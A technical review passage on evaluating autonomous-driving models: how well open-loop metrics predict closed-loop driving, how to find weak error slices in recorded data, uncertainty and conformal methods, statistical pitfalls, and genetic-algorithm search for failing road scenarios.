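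Part of the disagreement comes from the open-loop limit of 2.5 degrees, which is probably about four times too lenient. A stricter limit would have caught more of the 150 missed failures, but it might also have rejected some of the 44 scenarios that the models passed in both tests. The rank correlation doesn't depend on the limits. It measures whether the car strays further in scenarios with larger steering errors, and it is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if there is no consistent relation. For all three models, it was above 0 but below 0.5. The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because Ul Haq and colleagues capped the distance from the lane centre at 1.5 metres, so drives that ended just outside the lane and drives that ended far outside it count as ties.

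These three models are also old and drive poorly. They learned from real recordings, and the test added snow, rain and fog. If a model failed 5% of its drives instead of 83%, an open-loop pass would nearly always precede a successful drive, simply because failures would be rare. The percentages therefore don't apply to current models.

### Scores for planned paths

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded real drives, checks whether a planned path would be safe instead of measuring its distance from the recorded one. The model receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and plans four seconds of driving. A program then moves a simulated car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. NAVSIM is still an open-loop test, because the model never receives sensor data that results from its own plan. In a second version, the model also plans from a view near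 the human driver's position four seconds later, but the images for that view are also prepared in advance.

The score in the first version is

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the plan avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so violating either can reduce it to zero. TTC rewards keeping enough time before a possible collision, C rewards comfort, and EP rewards progress along the route. A safe and comfortable plan scores 11/12 (0.92) with 80% progress and still scores 7/12 (0.58) with none.

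Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for methods tested on both benchmarks. They first compared distance error with driving score for seven methods and report a rank correlation of -0.36, which is not statistically significant. A useful error measure should give a value near -1, since smaller errors should go with higher scores. However, the numbers in their printed table give about -0.14. Leaving out the method with by far the largest distance error changes this to +0.37, which means larger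 errors tend to go with higher scores. With so few methods, we can safely conclude only that the table shows no reliable relation.

NAVSIM's score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. With so few methods, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.98. The correlation also depends heavily on the weakest methods, and is only 0.6 among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores. Wang and colleagues took the numbers from several papers, and acknowledge that the versions of a method tested on the two benchmarks may differ in their image-processing network or training data. The driving score of a single model can also vary by about 5 points from run to run, more than the gap between some neighbours in the ranking.

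The rankings differ most for SafeDrive, a method that places third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues think it drives too cautiously, which Bench2Drive penalizes more than NAVSIM does. Their own data don't support this very well, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the two methods that overtook it on Bench2Drive. They also explain that slow driving is reported separately from the driving score, so it shouldn't have lowered SafeDrive's score as they suggest.

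Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, report results less favourable to NAVSIM. They tested six models on NAVSIM and on three closed-loop simulators (AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey), which recreate real drives and produce a new image from wherever the model steers the car. From their table, the rank correlation between the models' NAVSIM and closed-loop scores is about +0.3 on HUGSIM, +0.1 on Odyssey and -0.6 on AlpaSim.

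Two of these six models had trained on AlpaSim scenes. One is Lao Siji, which the group made by training the driver-assistance model openpilot further, partly on situations its own driving had led to. It scored 88.5 on NAVSIM, well below the 93.7 of a model called DrivoR, but on AlpaSim it scored 0.907 and DrivoR 0.349. Without the two AlpaSim-trained models, the correlations become 0.8 on both HUGSIM and Odyssey and -0.2 on AlpaSim. Four models are also too few to establish a correlation, but the change makes sense, because practice at recovering from its own mistakes should help a model much more in closed loop than on a test that starts every plan from where a human had driven.

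Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested a larger sample of 82 models, all in CARLA. Two error measures that Codevilla and colleagues had proposed correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. Aich and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.69 by giving errors more weight where the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how much the model's outputs varied across several runs with random parts of the network switched off. However, the 82 models are variants of a few designs, and many are the same network at different stages of training or with some parts deliberately disabled. In a small real-world trial with a remote-controlled car on longer routes, the plain error predicted the driving score better than the weighted error.

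### Close to the human path, and still a collision

Correlations across models don't show whether a particular plan will lead to a failure. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) examines the plans that a single model, VaVAM, made while driving in HUGSIM. The plans were closer to the human's path in drives that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 metres) than in completed drives (2.0 metres).

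HUGSIM may explain much of this reversal. Gao and colleagues' LaWanle paper reports that 81% of HUGSIM scenarios contain vehicles that weren't there when the human drove. A replay of the human drive, which can't react to these vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. In such scenarios, a model sometimes has to leave the human's path to avoid a crash. The result still counts against distance error as a measure, but it doesn't mean that staying close to a human driver is dangerous in general.

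Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by smoothing each plan before passing it to the controller, without moving its endpoint. This changed the average distance from the human's path by only about 3 centimetres, and for one of the two models it moved the plans slightly further away. Yet the closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 for VaVAM and from 27.8 to 37.3 for UniAD. Before smoothing, 44% of the points in VaVAM's plans required the car to exceed a limit on acceleration, turning rate or how abruptly these change. A distance measure treats each point separately, so it doesn't detect when a path is too jagged for the controller to follow.

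### A failure region that NAVSIM misses

The LaWanle results are the clearest case of an open-loop test missing a failure region in current models. Gao and colleagues tested four models on only the NAVSIM samples in which the car turns at a junction. Under a strict rule, 86–95% of the plans succeeded. When the same models drove turns in the three closed-loop simulators, they passed only 9–68%, even though the rule was more lenient. A replay of the human drive passed 88–100%.

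The failures were concentrated in turns. On Odyssey, four models passed 33–56% of turns but 87–91% of equally long stretches of straight road. Errors build up on straight road too, but the models usually steer back in time. NAVSIM tests whether a model can plan a turn from a good position, which most of these models can do. The closed-loop test also requires them to recover when they enter a turn slightly wrong.

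However, a turn can be partly inside the failure region, with the result depending on the car's exact starting state. On HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues started each turn from eight slightly different states, varying the car's sideways position by half a metre, its heading by 3 degrees, its speed by 1 metre per second, or its distance to the junction. For most models, 23% to 41% of turns had both passes and failures. Ten metres before the junction, four in five runs had a heading within 2 degrees of that in the runs that went on to pass, but two in five of those close runs still failed. Describing such a turn requires a probability of failure, which a tester can't estimate from a single plan at a single recorded position.

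Closed-loop results are also an imperfect reference. WA-JEPA, one of the models tested, passed 68% of turns on HUGSIM but only 9% on AlpaSim, so a low correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores partly reflects differences between simulators. In some closed-loop tests, the other traffic also can't react to the tested car. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replays the recorded movements of other vehicles because existing models of reactive traffic can be unstable at busy intersections. If the tested car arrives two seconds later than the original car, it may collide with a vehicle whose real driver would have braked.

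### When both kinds of result improve together

The best evidence in favour of open-loop testing comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the robotaxi company Waymo. The team trained 84 models of one simple design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, to predict how road users will move. Open-loop error fell approximately as a power law as training computation increased. The team then adapted models from the series to drive a route and tested them in 30-second simulations, where the number of closed-loop failures fell along a similar curve. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once.

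Their experiment has the advantage of changing only the scale of training, but three features of it probably make the agreement look closer than it would be for a camera-based model:

- A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, but also if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The closed-loop measure is therefore partly a measure of similarity to the human, like the open-loop one.
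- The team used closed-loop simulations to adjust how assertively each model drove before comparing them. A purely open-loop evaluation would not include this step.
- The models received the positions of road users and a map instead of camera images. A failure caused by glare or fog could not occur in the way it does in a model that steers from images.

All the models in the Waymo study had the same basic design, so the study didn't test whether the relation holds between different designs. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that it also showed the relation failing to hold between them.

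Other studies of scale disagree with one another. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that open-loop error fell steadily with more training data, while closed-loop performance did not keep improving in the same way. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports smooth improvement in both, including fewer collisions and more drives that reached their goal. In that study, the trend was strong for most types of manoeuvre, but the results for reversing varied widely because the data contained so few examples.

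These findings are compatible with the failures of open-loop testing described above. More data and computation can make a model of a given design better both at planning from positions the human driver reached and at recovering from its own errors, so its open-loop results and its driving improve together. But smoothing the plans or training on the model's own mistakes can improve its driving while hardly changing its open-loop results. Developers can therefore trust open-loop errors more when comparing small and large versions of the same model than when comparing unrelated models. In either case, they can't tell from the total number of failures whether the remaining ones are at junctions, in fog or spread evenly.

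### Locating a failure region from recorded errors

Open-loop testing would still save a lot of work if a team knew when to trust it. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to find the conditions in which it can be trusted. They used one learning algorithm to pick out the attributes that best predicted whether the two tests would agree, and another to turn these into simple rules. They then ran more scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. The study took more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation.

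The most accurate rule for predicting agreement reached 71%, for Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings. A rule for Autumn reached 95%, but it predicted disagreement, on curved roads. For Chauffeur, curved roads weakly predicted agreement (55%), because Chauffeur steered so badly on them that it often failed both tests. The conditions in which open-loop results are reliable therefore depend on the model, and finding them requires the closed-loop tests that the team had hoped to avoid.

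The formula y = b/k suggests why. A condition such as low sun can increase b, the steering error at the lane centre, reduce k, the model's tendency to steer back, or do both. The numbers below are again invented. They are for a car with 0.668 metres of room on each side and an open-loop limit of 0.84 degrees, which is the tolerance at 20 mph from the previous section.

| Condition | Error at the lane centre (b) | Correction per metre (k) | Open-loop result | Final offset | Closed-loop result |
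|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2° | 1.0° | Pass | 0.2 m | Pass |
| Low sun | 0.9° | 1.0° | Fail | 0.9 m | Fail |
| Fog | 0.2° | 0.2° | Pass | 1.0 m | Fail |

An open-loop map of this model's failures would include the low-sun region but miss the fog region. In fog, the model steers as well as usual from the centre of the lane, but it hardly reacts once the car starts to drift. To find this failure, the team would need images from off-centre positions or would have to let the model drive, because more recordings of well-centred driving in fog wouldn't reveal it.

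Open-loop errors are still an easy way to choose which conditions to test first in closed loop. Conditions that produce a large, persistent error in one direction, such as low sun, should come first. But even there, the recorded error doesn't show where the failure region begins, because that also depends on how strongly the model corrects when the car drifts. With a correction of 1 degree per metre, the car leaves its lane once the error at the centre exceeds 0.668 degrees, which is still within the open-loop limit. With a correction of 2 degrees per metre, it stays in its lane until the error reaches 1.34 degrees.

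## How can weak regions be found in data already recorded?

Developers look for weak regions in recorded data by grouping frames that share a condition, such as night or the approach to a junction, and looking for groups where the model's errors are unusually large. Researchers call such a group an error slice. Grouping frames by conditions that are already labelled works for steering models and takes little effort. Automated methods can also propose the conditions, but their inventors have tested them mainly on image classifiers and object detectors. Any search through hundreds of groups turns up some that look bad by chance, so a slice is only a hypothesis until the model also shows unusually large errors under the same condition on drives that weren't used to find it.

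### Slices from labelled conditions

Let ℓ be the model's loss on a frame, for example its absolute steering error. A set of frames S is an error slice if its average loss exceeds the average over the whole data set by more than a chosen margin τ:

$$E[\ell\mid S]-E[\ell]>\tau .$$

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) and *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both start from this definition. *Domino* (2022) instead compares the slice with the frames outside it. If the slice makes up a fraction a of the data, its difference from the whole dataset is (1 − a) times its difference from the frames outside it, so the choice only matters for large slices. Any set of frames on which the model performs badly would satisfy the inequality, so all three papers also require the frames to have something in common that a person can recognise.

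Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2019), in *Learning Accurate, Comfortable and Human-like Driving*, matched recorded drives to a commercial digital map and used its attributes to slice about 10 hours of test driving. These are their final model's mean absolute errors, with steering in degrees at the steering wheel:

| Part of the test set | Steering error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| All frames | 7.96° | 4.79 km/h |
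| Near a traffic light or pedestrian crossing in town | 12.68° | 3.62 km/h |
| Winding road, radius under 100 m, no intersection nearby | 8.39° | 3.46 km/h |
| Less than 20 m before an intersection | 17.12° | 4.38 km/h |

In all three slices, the steering error is above average and the speed error is below average, so a model with two outputs needs a separate search for each output. The slices also show a worsening that the average hides. When the group added comfort and human-likeness to the training objective, the overall steering error fell from 8.41 to 7.96 degrees, but near traffic lights and crossings it rose from 10.22 to 12.68 degrees.

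Combining the labels quickly produces too many slices to inspect. When Zhang and colleagues ran an earlier method, HiBug2, on about 12,000 images, it produced 183 slices from single attributes, 713 from pairs and 2,770 from triples.

### What changes when the loss is continuous

Many slice-discovery methods need each prediction to be either right or wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), for example, works with classifiers that first predict named concepts and then derive the label from them. It clusters the misclassified images by their predicted concepts and names the concepts that most affect which cluster an image falls into. A steering model has no misclassified images, so a team would first have to choose an error tolerance, and the method would then treat an error just over that tolerance the same as one ten times as large.

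Keeping the size of the error avoids this, but a degree of steering error does more harm at higher speed. At an intersection taken at 30 km/h, the tolerance from the section on steering errors is 14.5 degrees at the steering wheel, so an error of 17.12 degrees is 1.2 times the tolerance. On the winding road, a driver might take a bend with a radius just under 100 metres at about 50 km/h, where the tolerance is 5.2 degrees and an error of 8.39 degrees is 1.6 times the tolerance. These ratios are rough, because the speeds are assumed and an average of absolute errors doesn't show how long the car steered the wrong way. But relative to the tolerance, the winding road is worse than the intersection, which reverses the order in the table. A sensible loss for slicing therefore averages the signed error over a second or two, takes the absolute value of that average, and divides it by the tolerance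 at that speed.

The team must also decide how to summarise the losses within a slice. The invented slices below have 100 frames each, and losses are given as multiples of the tolerance. The 95th percentile is the loss that 95 of the 100 frames don't exceed. The last column is the mean loss of the worst 5 frames, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5%. Bold marks the worst slice by each measure.

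| Slice | Losses | Mean | Share beyond tolerance | 95th percentile | CVaR (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 100 frames at 0.9 | **0.90** | 0% | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Wet road | 30 at 1.1, 70 at 0.3 | 0.54 | **30%** | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Junctions | 10 at 2.5, 90 at 0.2 | 0.43 | 10% | **2.5** | 2.50 |
| Tunnel exits | 4 at 6.0, 96 at 0.1 | 0.34 | 4% | 0.1 | **4.82** |

Each measure ranks a different slice first, and ranking by CVaR exactly reverses the ranking by mean. Dusk contains no failures, but its high mean is still a useful warning. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed, so if the car drove 6% faster, the error in every dusk frame would exceed it. The 95th percentile does not reveal the problem at tunnel exits because fewer than 5% of the frames there are bad.

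The share beyond tolerance is the natural first choice because it follows the failure criterion directly. CVaR is a useful second choice because a brief, large error can be enough to cause a crash. In tests by Codevilla and colleagues, two models had similar average errors, but one completed most trials while the other made a brief, large error in a turn and crashed in every trial. However, CVaR uses very few frames, only five here, so one wrongly recorded steering angle could put a harmless slice at the top of the ranking.

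### Clusters in learned features

Where nobody has labelled the conditions, Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, groups images by their learned features, which it takes from a network trained beforehand on other data. It links each image to the images with the most similar features, and then gives each image i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_jq_{ij},$$

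where q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to no more than a chosen share α of the number of images. The first sum favours images with high losses, and the second favours images that are linked to one another. With λ = 0, the method would simply pick the worst share α of the data, whose mean loss is the CVaR of the whole set.

The second sum makes the result describable. Yu and colleagues searched BDD100K, a large set of driving images, for slices in which an object detector missed or misplaced pedestrians. The detector's average precision, a score where higher is better, was 71.4% overall and 53.8% in the slice that MCSD found. The sample images they show from that slice were all taken at night, whereas a sample of the images with the highest losses had hardly any common pattern.

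MCSD needs only a loss for each image, so a team could give it steering errors unchanged, though Yu and colleagues didn't try this. Domino and several similar methods need a classifier's label probabilities, so they can't use steering errors directly.

A cluster can also suggest the wrong description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) treats each discovered slice as a hypothesis that someone still has to validate. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites evidence that models often do no worse than usual on all the images that match the description. Suppose a cluster contains 60 night frames with large steering errors, and the recordings contain 5,000 night frames. If the model steers normally on the other 4,940, night alone doesn't explain the errors, and the cause may be something narrower, such as wet asphalt reflecting street lamps.

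### GH-ESD step by step

Zhang and colleagues at Apple avoid this problem by writing the description first and then testing it on every relevant example. Their method works on single objects, or on whole images when the failure concerns the whole scene.

1. A language model lists conditions that could make the task hard, such as "bicycle at night". This needs no data.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, captions parts of sample images. A language model then turns attributes that recur in the captions into further hypotheses.
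3. For each hypothesis and each object, the vision-language model answers whether the description fits. The score c is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 1.
4. The method keeps objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by score, and moves a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line to the loss as a function of c.
5. If the steepest of these lines has a slope above 0.2, the hypothesis counts as an error slice.

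The last two steps rely on the idea that if heavy occlusion causes errors, objects that fit the description better should have more errors. To test the method, three researchers defined 21 kinds of failure for object detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching examples to these and to 21 more for segmentation, which means outlining objects. For detection, GH-ESD produced 102 slices, of which 74% matched a defined failure, and these covered 90% of the defined failures. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and these covered 71% of the defined failures. A language model judged whether the slices matched the failures.

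However, the benchmark is easier than real data. The team replaced the model's predictions with correct answers on every example outside the defined failures, so the benchmark contains no other errors. The slope test also looks fragile. Zhang and colleagues give five objects as an example minimum window. If five objects have scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and only the last is an error, the fitted slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. The slopes they report for one hypothesis are around 1, which suggests wider windows in practice. They also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which worked about as well and is the safer choice.

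Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD on object detection, segmentation and image classification, but not on steering angles or planned paths. The method could be applied to these too, since the loss can be any number. A team doing so would have to choose a new slope threshold, because the slope depends on the units of the loss, and would probably score short clips instead of single objects.

### Slices of planned paths

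Published work on planned paths only partly answers this question. The nearest equivalent to slice discovery is *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which six vision-language models planned paths through recorded work zones. The study counted a path as a failure if it was on average more than 50 pixels from the reference and its endpoint was more than 100 pixels away. A scenario counted as failed if more than half of its cases did, and 70–82% of scenarios failed, depending on the model.

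The researchers took images on which every model failed and described each as a graph of objects such as cones and barriers, with their direction, distance and lane relative to the car. They merged similar graphs and clustered them by structure and image features. This gave 10 clusters, which people reduced to 8 failure patterns.

Two choices limit what can be concluded from these patterns. The first is setting the error limit in pixels. A pixel near the top of the road in the image covers far more ground than one just in front of the bonnet, so the same limit allows very different errors in metres. The second, more important choice is clustering only the failures. This shows which scenes are common among failures, but not whether they are just as common among successes. If cones on the left appear in 40% of failures and 40% of successes, their presence doesn't help explain the failures.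 The excess-loss definition requires comparing failures with successes in this way.

*CorrectAD* (2025) also starts from failures, which it defines as planned paths that would lead to a collision. Experts describe the cause of each failure, a language model extracts keywords from the descriptions, and a clustering algorithm groups them into classes of causes. These classes have readable names from the start, but they depend on the experts recognising the cause. CorrectAD's formal definition also takes the failures from the training data. According to Yu and colleagues, a model's mistakes on that data are much less informative about how it will perform on new data.

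Other researchers group scenes by whether the planner failed in them. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tests a planner with an added limit on how far ahead it may drive, and calls a scene hard if the original planner failed one of the benchmark's basic checks on it. The limit raised the score by 3.7 points on the 344 hard scenes and lowered it by 2.1 on the other 10,451. It helped in hard scenes even when the stated free distance was wrong, apparently because stopping earlier was enough. Scenes chosen for their bad scores also have little room to get worse. This definition of "hard" can't describe a failure region, because nobody can tell that a scene is hard until the planner has failed in it.

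For steering, the map-based slices from 2019 remain the clearest example. However, some steering errors may not fit any slice that a person could describe. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds only a weak relation between what is visible in a scene and whether a model predicts other vehicles' paths badly, and the same may be true of steering errors.

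### Looking for failures without correct answers

When the model itself is driving, or when images come from a camera that didn't log the steering, there is no human steering angle to compare the output with. Developers then need a substitute for the error, and the usual one is the model's uncertainty. (Its use as a warning on the road is a separate matter.)

Uncertainty alone can miss regions where a model fails. Thiagarajan and colleagues show this with a simple curve that drops suddenly between two training points. Models trained without data from the drop predict similar wrong values there, so the uncertainty is low even though the error is high. Their method, PAGER, therefore computes two scores from a network that takes a training example r, called the anchor, and the difference x − r instead of the input x itself. The network is trained to give the same answer for x whichever anchor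 is used.

The uncertainty is the spread of the predictions for x over K different anchors:

$$\sigma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(F([r_k,\,x-r_k])-\mu\bigr)^2},$$

where F is the network and μ is the mean prediction. The second score, called non-conformity, reverses the roles. The new input becomes the anchor, and the network predicts the outputs of training examples, whose correct values y_r are known:

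$$s(x)=\max_{r}\,\bigl|y_r-F([x,\,r-x])\bigr| .$$

A large value means that x is a poor reference point for the network's training data, which suggests that x doesn't fit the pattern of that data. About 100 randomly chosen training examples are enough. A slower variant measures how much x would have to change to work as a reference point.

PAGER then divides each score into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, and combines them into four levels:

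| | Low non-conformity | Moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low uncertainty** | In distribution | In distribution | Low risk |
| **Moderate uncertainty** | Low risk | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| **High uncertainty** | Moderate risk | Moderate risk | High risk |

Thiagarajan and colleagues checked the levels on test data with known answers. The false negative rate is the share of samples in the two safer levels whose true error is among the largest 20%. The false positive rate is the share of samples in the two riskier levels whose true error is among the smallest 20%. Assigning levels at random would give about 20% on both. Two further measures show how much the errors of neighbouring levels overlap.

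In the test closest to driving, a network predicts the control action for an F-16's ailerons, the flaps that roll the aircraft. When some middle output values were left out of training, PAGER's false negative rate was 0.9%, against 14.4% for DEUP, an earlier method that trains a second model to predict the errors. When the most extreme values were left out, the rates were 9.6% for PAGER and 18.4% for DEUP, which was hardly better than chance. This second case is similar to that of a steering model trained on few sharp bends.

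PAGER's advantage over DEUP is also smaller when labelled data from the new conditions is available. In a test where networks estimated how far an image had been rotated, PAGER's false negative rate was 3.3% and DEUP's was 14.9% without such data. With extra data for calibration, the rates were 2.6% and 4.6%.

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested PAGER on mathematical functions, tables of measurements and simple images, but not on a driving model. PAGER always puts the quarter of samples with the highest uncertainty in the two riskier levels, however good the model is. At least a quarter of the frames in a recording of dry, straight motorway would therefore be flagged, just as in a recording of a snowy mountain pass. Thiagarajan and colleagues present the lack of a fixed definition of failure as an advantage, and it is one for choosing which frames a person should examine first. But PAGER ranks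 samples against one another, so it can't show whether any of them exceeds a steering tolerance.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a limit, in degrees, on the steering error. The developer sets aside n frames with known steering angles that the model hasn't trained on, and sorts the model's absolute errors on them from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the limit is the error at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number. With 999 frames, that is the 900th smallest error. If it is 1.2 degrees, the developer reports each new prediction as the model's angle plus or minus 1.2 degrees, and the true angle will fall within that range at least 90% of the time.

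The proof holds for any model and requires only that the new frame be exchangeable with the 999, meaning that any order of the 1,000 frames is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest.

This argument fails if the 999 frames are sunny and the new one is foggy, because a foggy frame is more likely to rank among the largest errors. Suppose fog doubles every error. The 1.2-degree interval then covers only the foggy frames whose error would have been below 0.6 degrees in sunshine. If half of the foggy frames meet that condition, coverage is 50%, and the calculation doesn't show the drop. Thiagarajan and colleagues reject conformal prediction for unfamiliar data for this reason. Recalibrating on foggy frames restores the guarantee for fog, but someone must first know that recalibration for fog is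 necessary.

Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all conditions. If fog makes up 5% of both the calibration frames and the new ones, the interval could miss the true angle on every foggy frame and still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 94.7% of the other frames. To find weak regions, a developer would have to check coverage within each slice, which requires finding the slices first.

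### False alarms and repeated frames

If a team tests 1,000 candidate slices, each at the 5% significance level, on a model that is equally good everywhere, about 50 will look significantly worse than average by chance. The same calculation gives about 183 for HiBug2's 3,666 combinations and about 5 for GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, which is a good reason to test fewer and better descriptions. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), an early paper on automatic slice search, warned of such false discoveries. It compares slices by effect size, a normalised difference between the loss in a slice and the loss in the rest of the data. This helps to set aside differences too small to matter, but large differences can also arise by chance.

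The strictest correction divides the significance level by the number of slices, so each of the 1,000 would need a p-value below 0.00005. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the slice is no worse than the rest. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/1,000, and keeps the first k slices. If exactly 40 slices have p-values up to 0.002 and no larger k meets the condition, it keeps those 40. On average, no more than 5% of the slices it keeps are false alarms, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues report that the rank-correlation version of GH-ESD remained stable under this correction.

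It is simpler still to search one set of drives, pick perhaps ten slices, and test only those on another set. At the 5% level, the team should then expect at most 0.5 false alarms on average. The second set also corrects exaggerated error estimates, because the slice with the highest error out of 1,000 usually ranks first partly by luck, and its error tends to be smaller on new data.

All these calculations go wrong if they treat video frames as independent. At 20 frames per second, ten bad frames in a row last half a second and may be a single event, such as one flash of sun between two buildings. In the highway recordings that *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection* examines, prediction errors mostly stay low for long periods, with occasional high-risk episodes when vehicles change lanes or merge. A standard approximation for n frames from drives of m frames each gives the effective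 number of independent frames as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the correlation between losses in the same drive. With 10,000 frames from ten drives and a correlation of 0.1, the recording is worth about 99 independent frames.

In an invented example, a team has 3,000 foggy frames, of which 300 (10%) have errors beyond tolerance, compared with 4% of all other frames. If the frames are treated as independent, the difference is about 17 standard errors, which would survive any correction for multiple tests. But the foggy frames come from only six drives, and all 300 failures are from one of them. Among drives without fog, 10% contain a failure. If fog made no difference, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of six drives contained a failure. These six drives therefore can't establish that fog is dangerous for this model, though it may be.

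Counting drives instead of frames prevents this mistake. The team can also shuffle the condition labels among whole drives, repeat the entire search several hundred times, and record the worst slice each time. A real slice should be worse than nearly all of the slices recorded from shuffled data. This comparison accounts for the number of slices searched and the correlation between frames. Shuffling only works for conditions that stay the same throughout a drive, such as fog, so it can't be used for junctions, which a car enters and leaves during a drive.

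The fresh test set must also consist of whole drives. If neighbouring frames end up on both sides of the split, the second set will repeat chance patterns from the first. *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (2017) warns that a careless split makes steering prediction look much easier than it is, and so holds out two of its 11 video files, with an hour of driving, as the test set. This gives plenty of frames for measuring average error, but only two recordings for checking whether a suspected slice turns up again.

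## How does automated search find inputs that make the vehicle fail?

Automated search runs a driving model through a simulated test, scores how close the vehicle came to failing, and uses the score to choose the next tests. Unlike a search through recorded drives, it can reach conditions that nobody has driven in. It works well when the score worsens steadily as the vehicle gets closer to failing. When the score stays flat or measures something other than danger, search can do no better than random testing, as a replication study found for one prominent method. Search also produces unrealistic roads and unavoidable collisions unless the tester rules them out.

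### The search problem

The tester has to specify four things:

- the system under test, here the driving model together with the simulated car and its controller
- the parameter domain, which lists the scenario parameters that may change and the range of each
- the fitness function, which turns a drive into a number for the search to raise or lower
- the failure criterion, which decides whether the drive counts as a failure

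*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical goal of automated search as generating scenarios that lead to failures such as collisions.

For lane keeping, a natural fitness function is the smallest distance between the side of the car and the edge of its lane at any time during the drive. With lane width w, car width c and cross-track error e(t), this is

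$$f(x)=\min_t\left(\frac{w-c}{2}-|e(t)|\right).$$

The search looks for low values. A value below zero means that part of the car left the lane. In the 3.5-metre lane used earlier, a perfectly centred drive scores 0.668 metres.

*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) uses almost the same function, half the lane width minus the car's distance from the lane centre. This is larger than f by half the car's width, so it ranks roads in the same order. In this study, a drive fails when the share of the car's area outside the lane exceeds a threshold. The fitness function can differ from the failure criterion in this way, as long as fitness gets worse as the drive gets closer to failing.

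### One run of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a set of candidate tests, called a population, and builds new candidates from the best ones. In the following invented run, each road has six stretches of fixed curvature. Curvatures are in thousandths per metre, so 10 is a left-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres and −10 is a right-hand bend with the same radius.

1. The program draws four random roads, A to D.
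2. The lane-keeping model drives each road in the simulator, which records the cross-track error.
3. The program gives each road its fitness, the smallest distance to the lane edge.
4. It keeps the two roads with the lowest fitness, B and D, and drops A and C.
5. It cuts B and D in the middle and exchanges the halves (crossover). One new road, E, starts like D and ends like B. The other, F, starts like B and ends like D.
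6. It changes a randomly chosen value (mutation), here the fifth curvature of E from 10 to 14.
7. B, D, E and F form the next generation, and the program returns to step 2 to test the new roads.

| Road | Curvatures of the six stretches | Smallest distance to the lane edge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 10, 5, 0, 0 | 0.45 m |
| B | 2, −4, 0, 12, 10, 3 | 0.21 m |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0.58 m |
| D | −8, −12, −6, 0, 0, 2 | 0.30 m |
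| E | −8, −12, −6, 12, 14, 3 | **−0.09 m** |
| F | 2, −4, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.60 m |

The car stays in its lane on roads B and D. Road E joins D's right-hand bend to B's left-hand bend, and the car is still off-centre from the first bend when it reaches the second. Road F combines the gentle halves of B and D, and the next selection will remove it.

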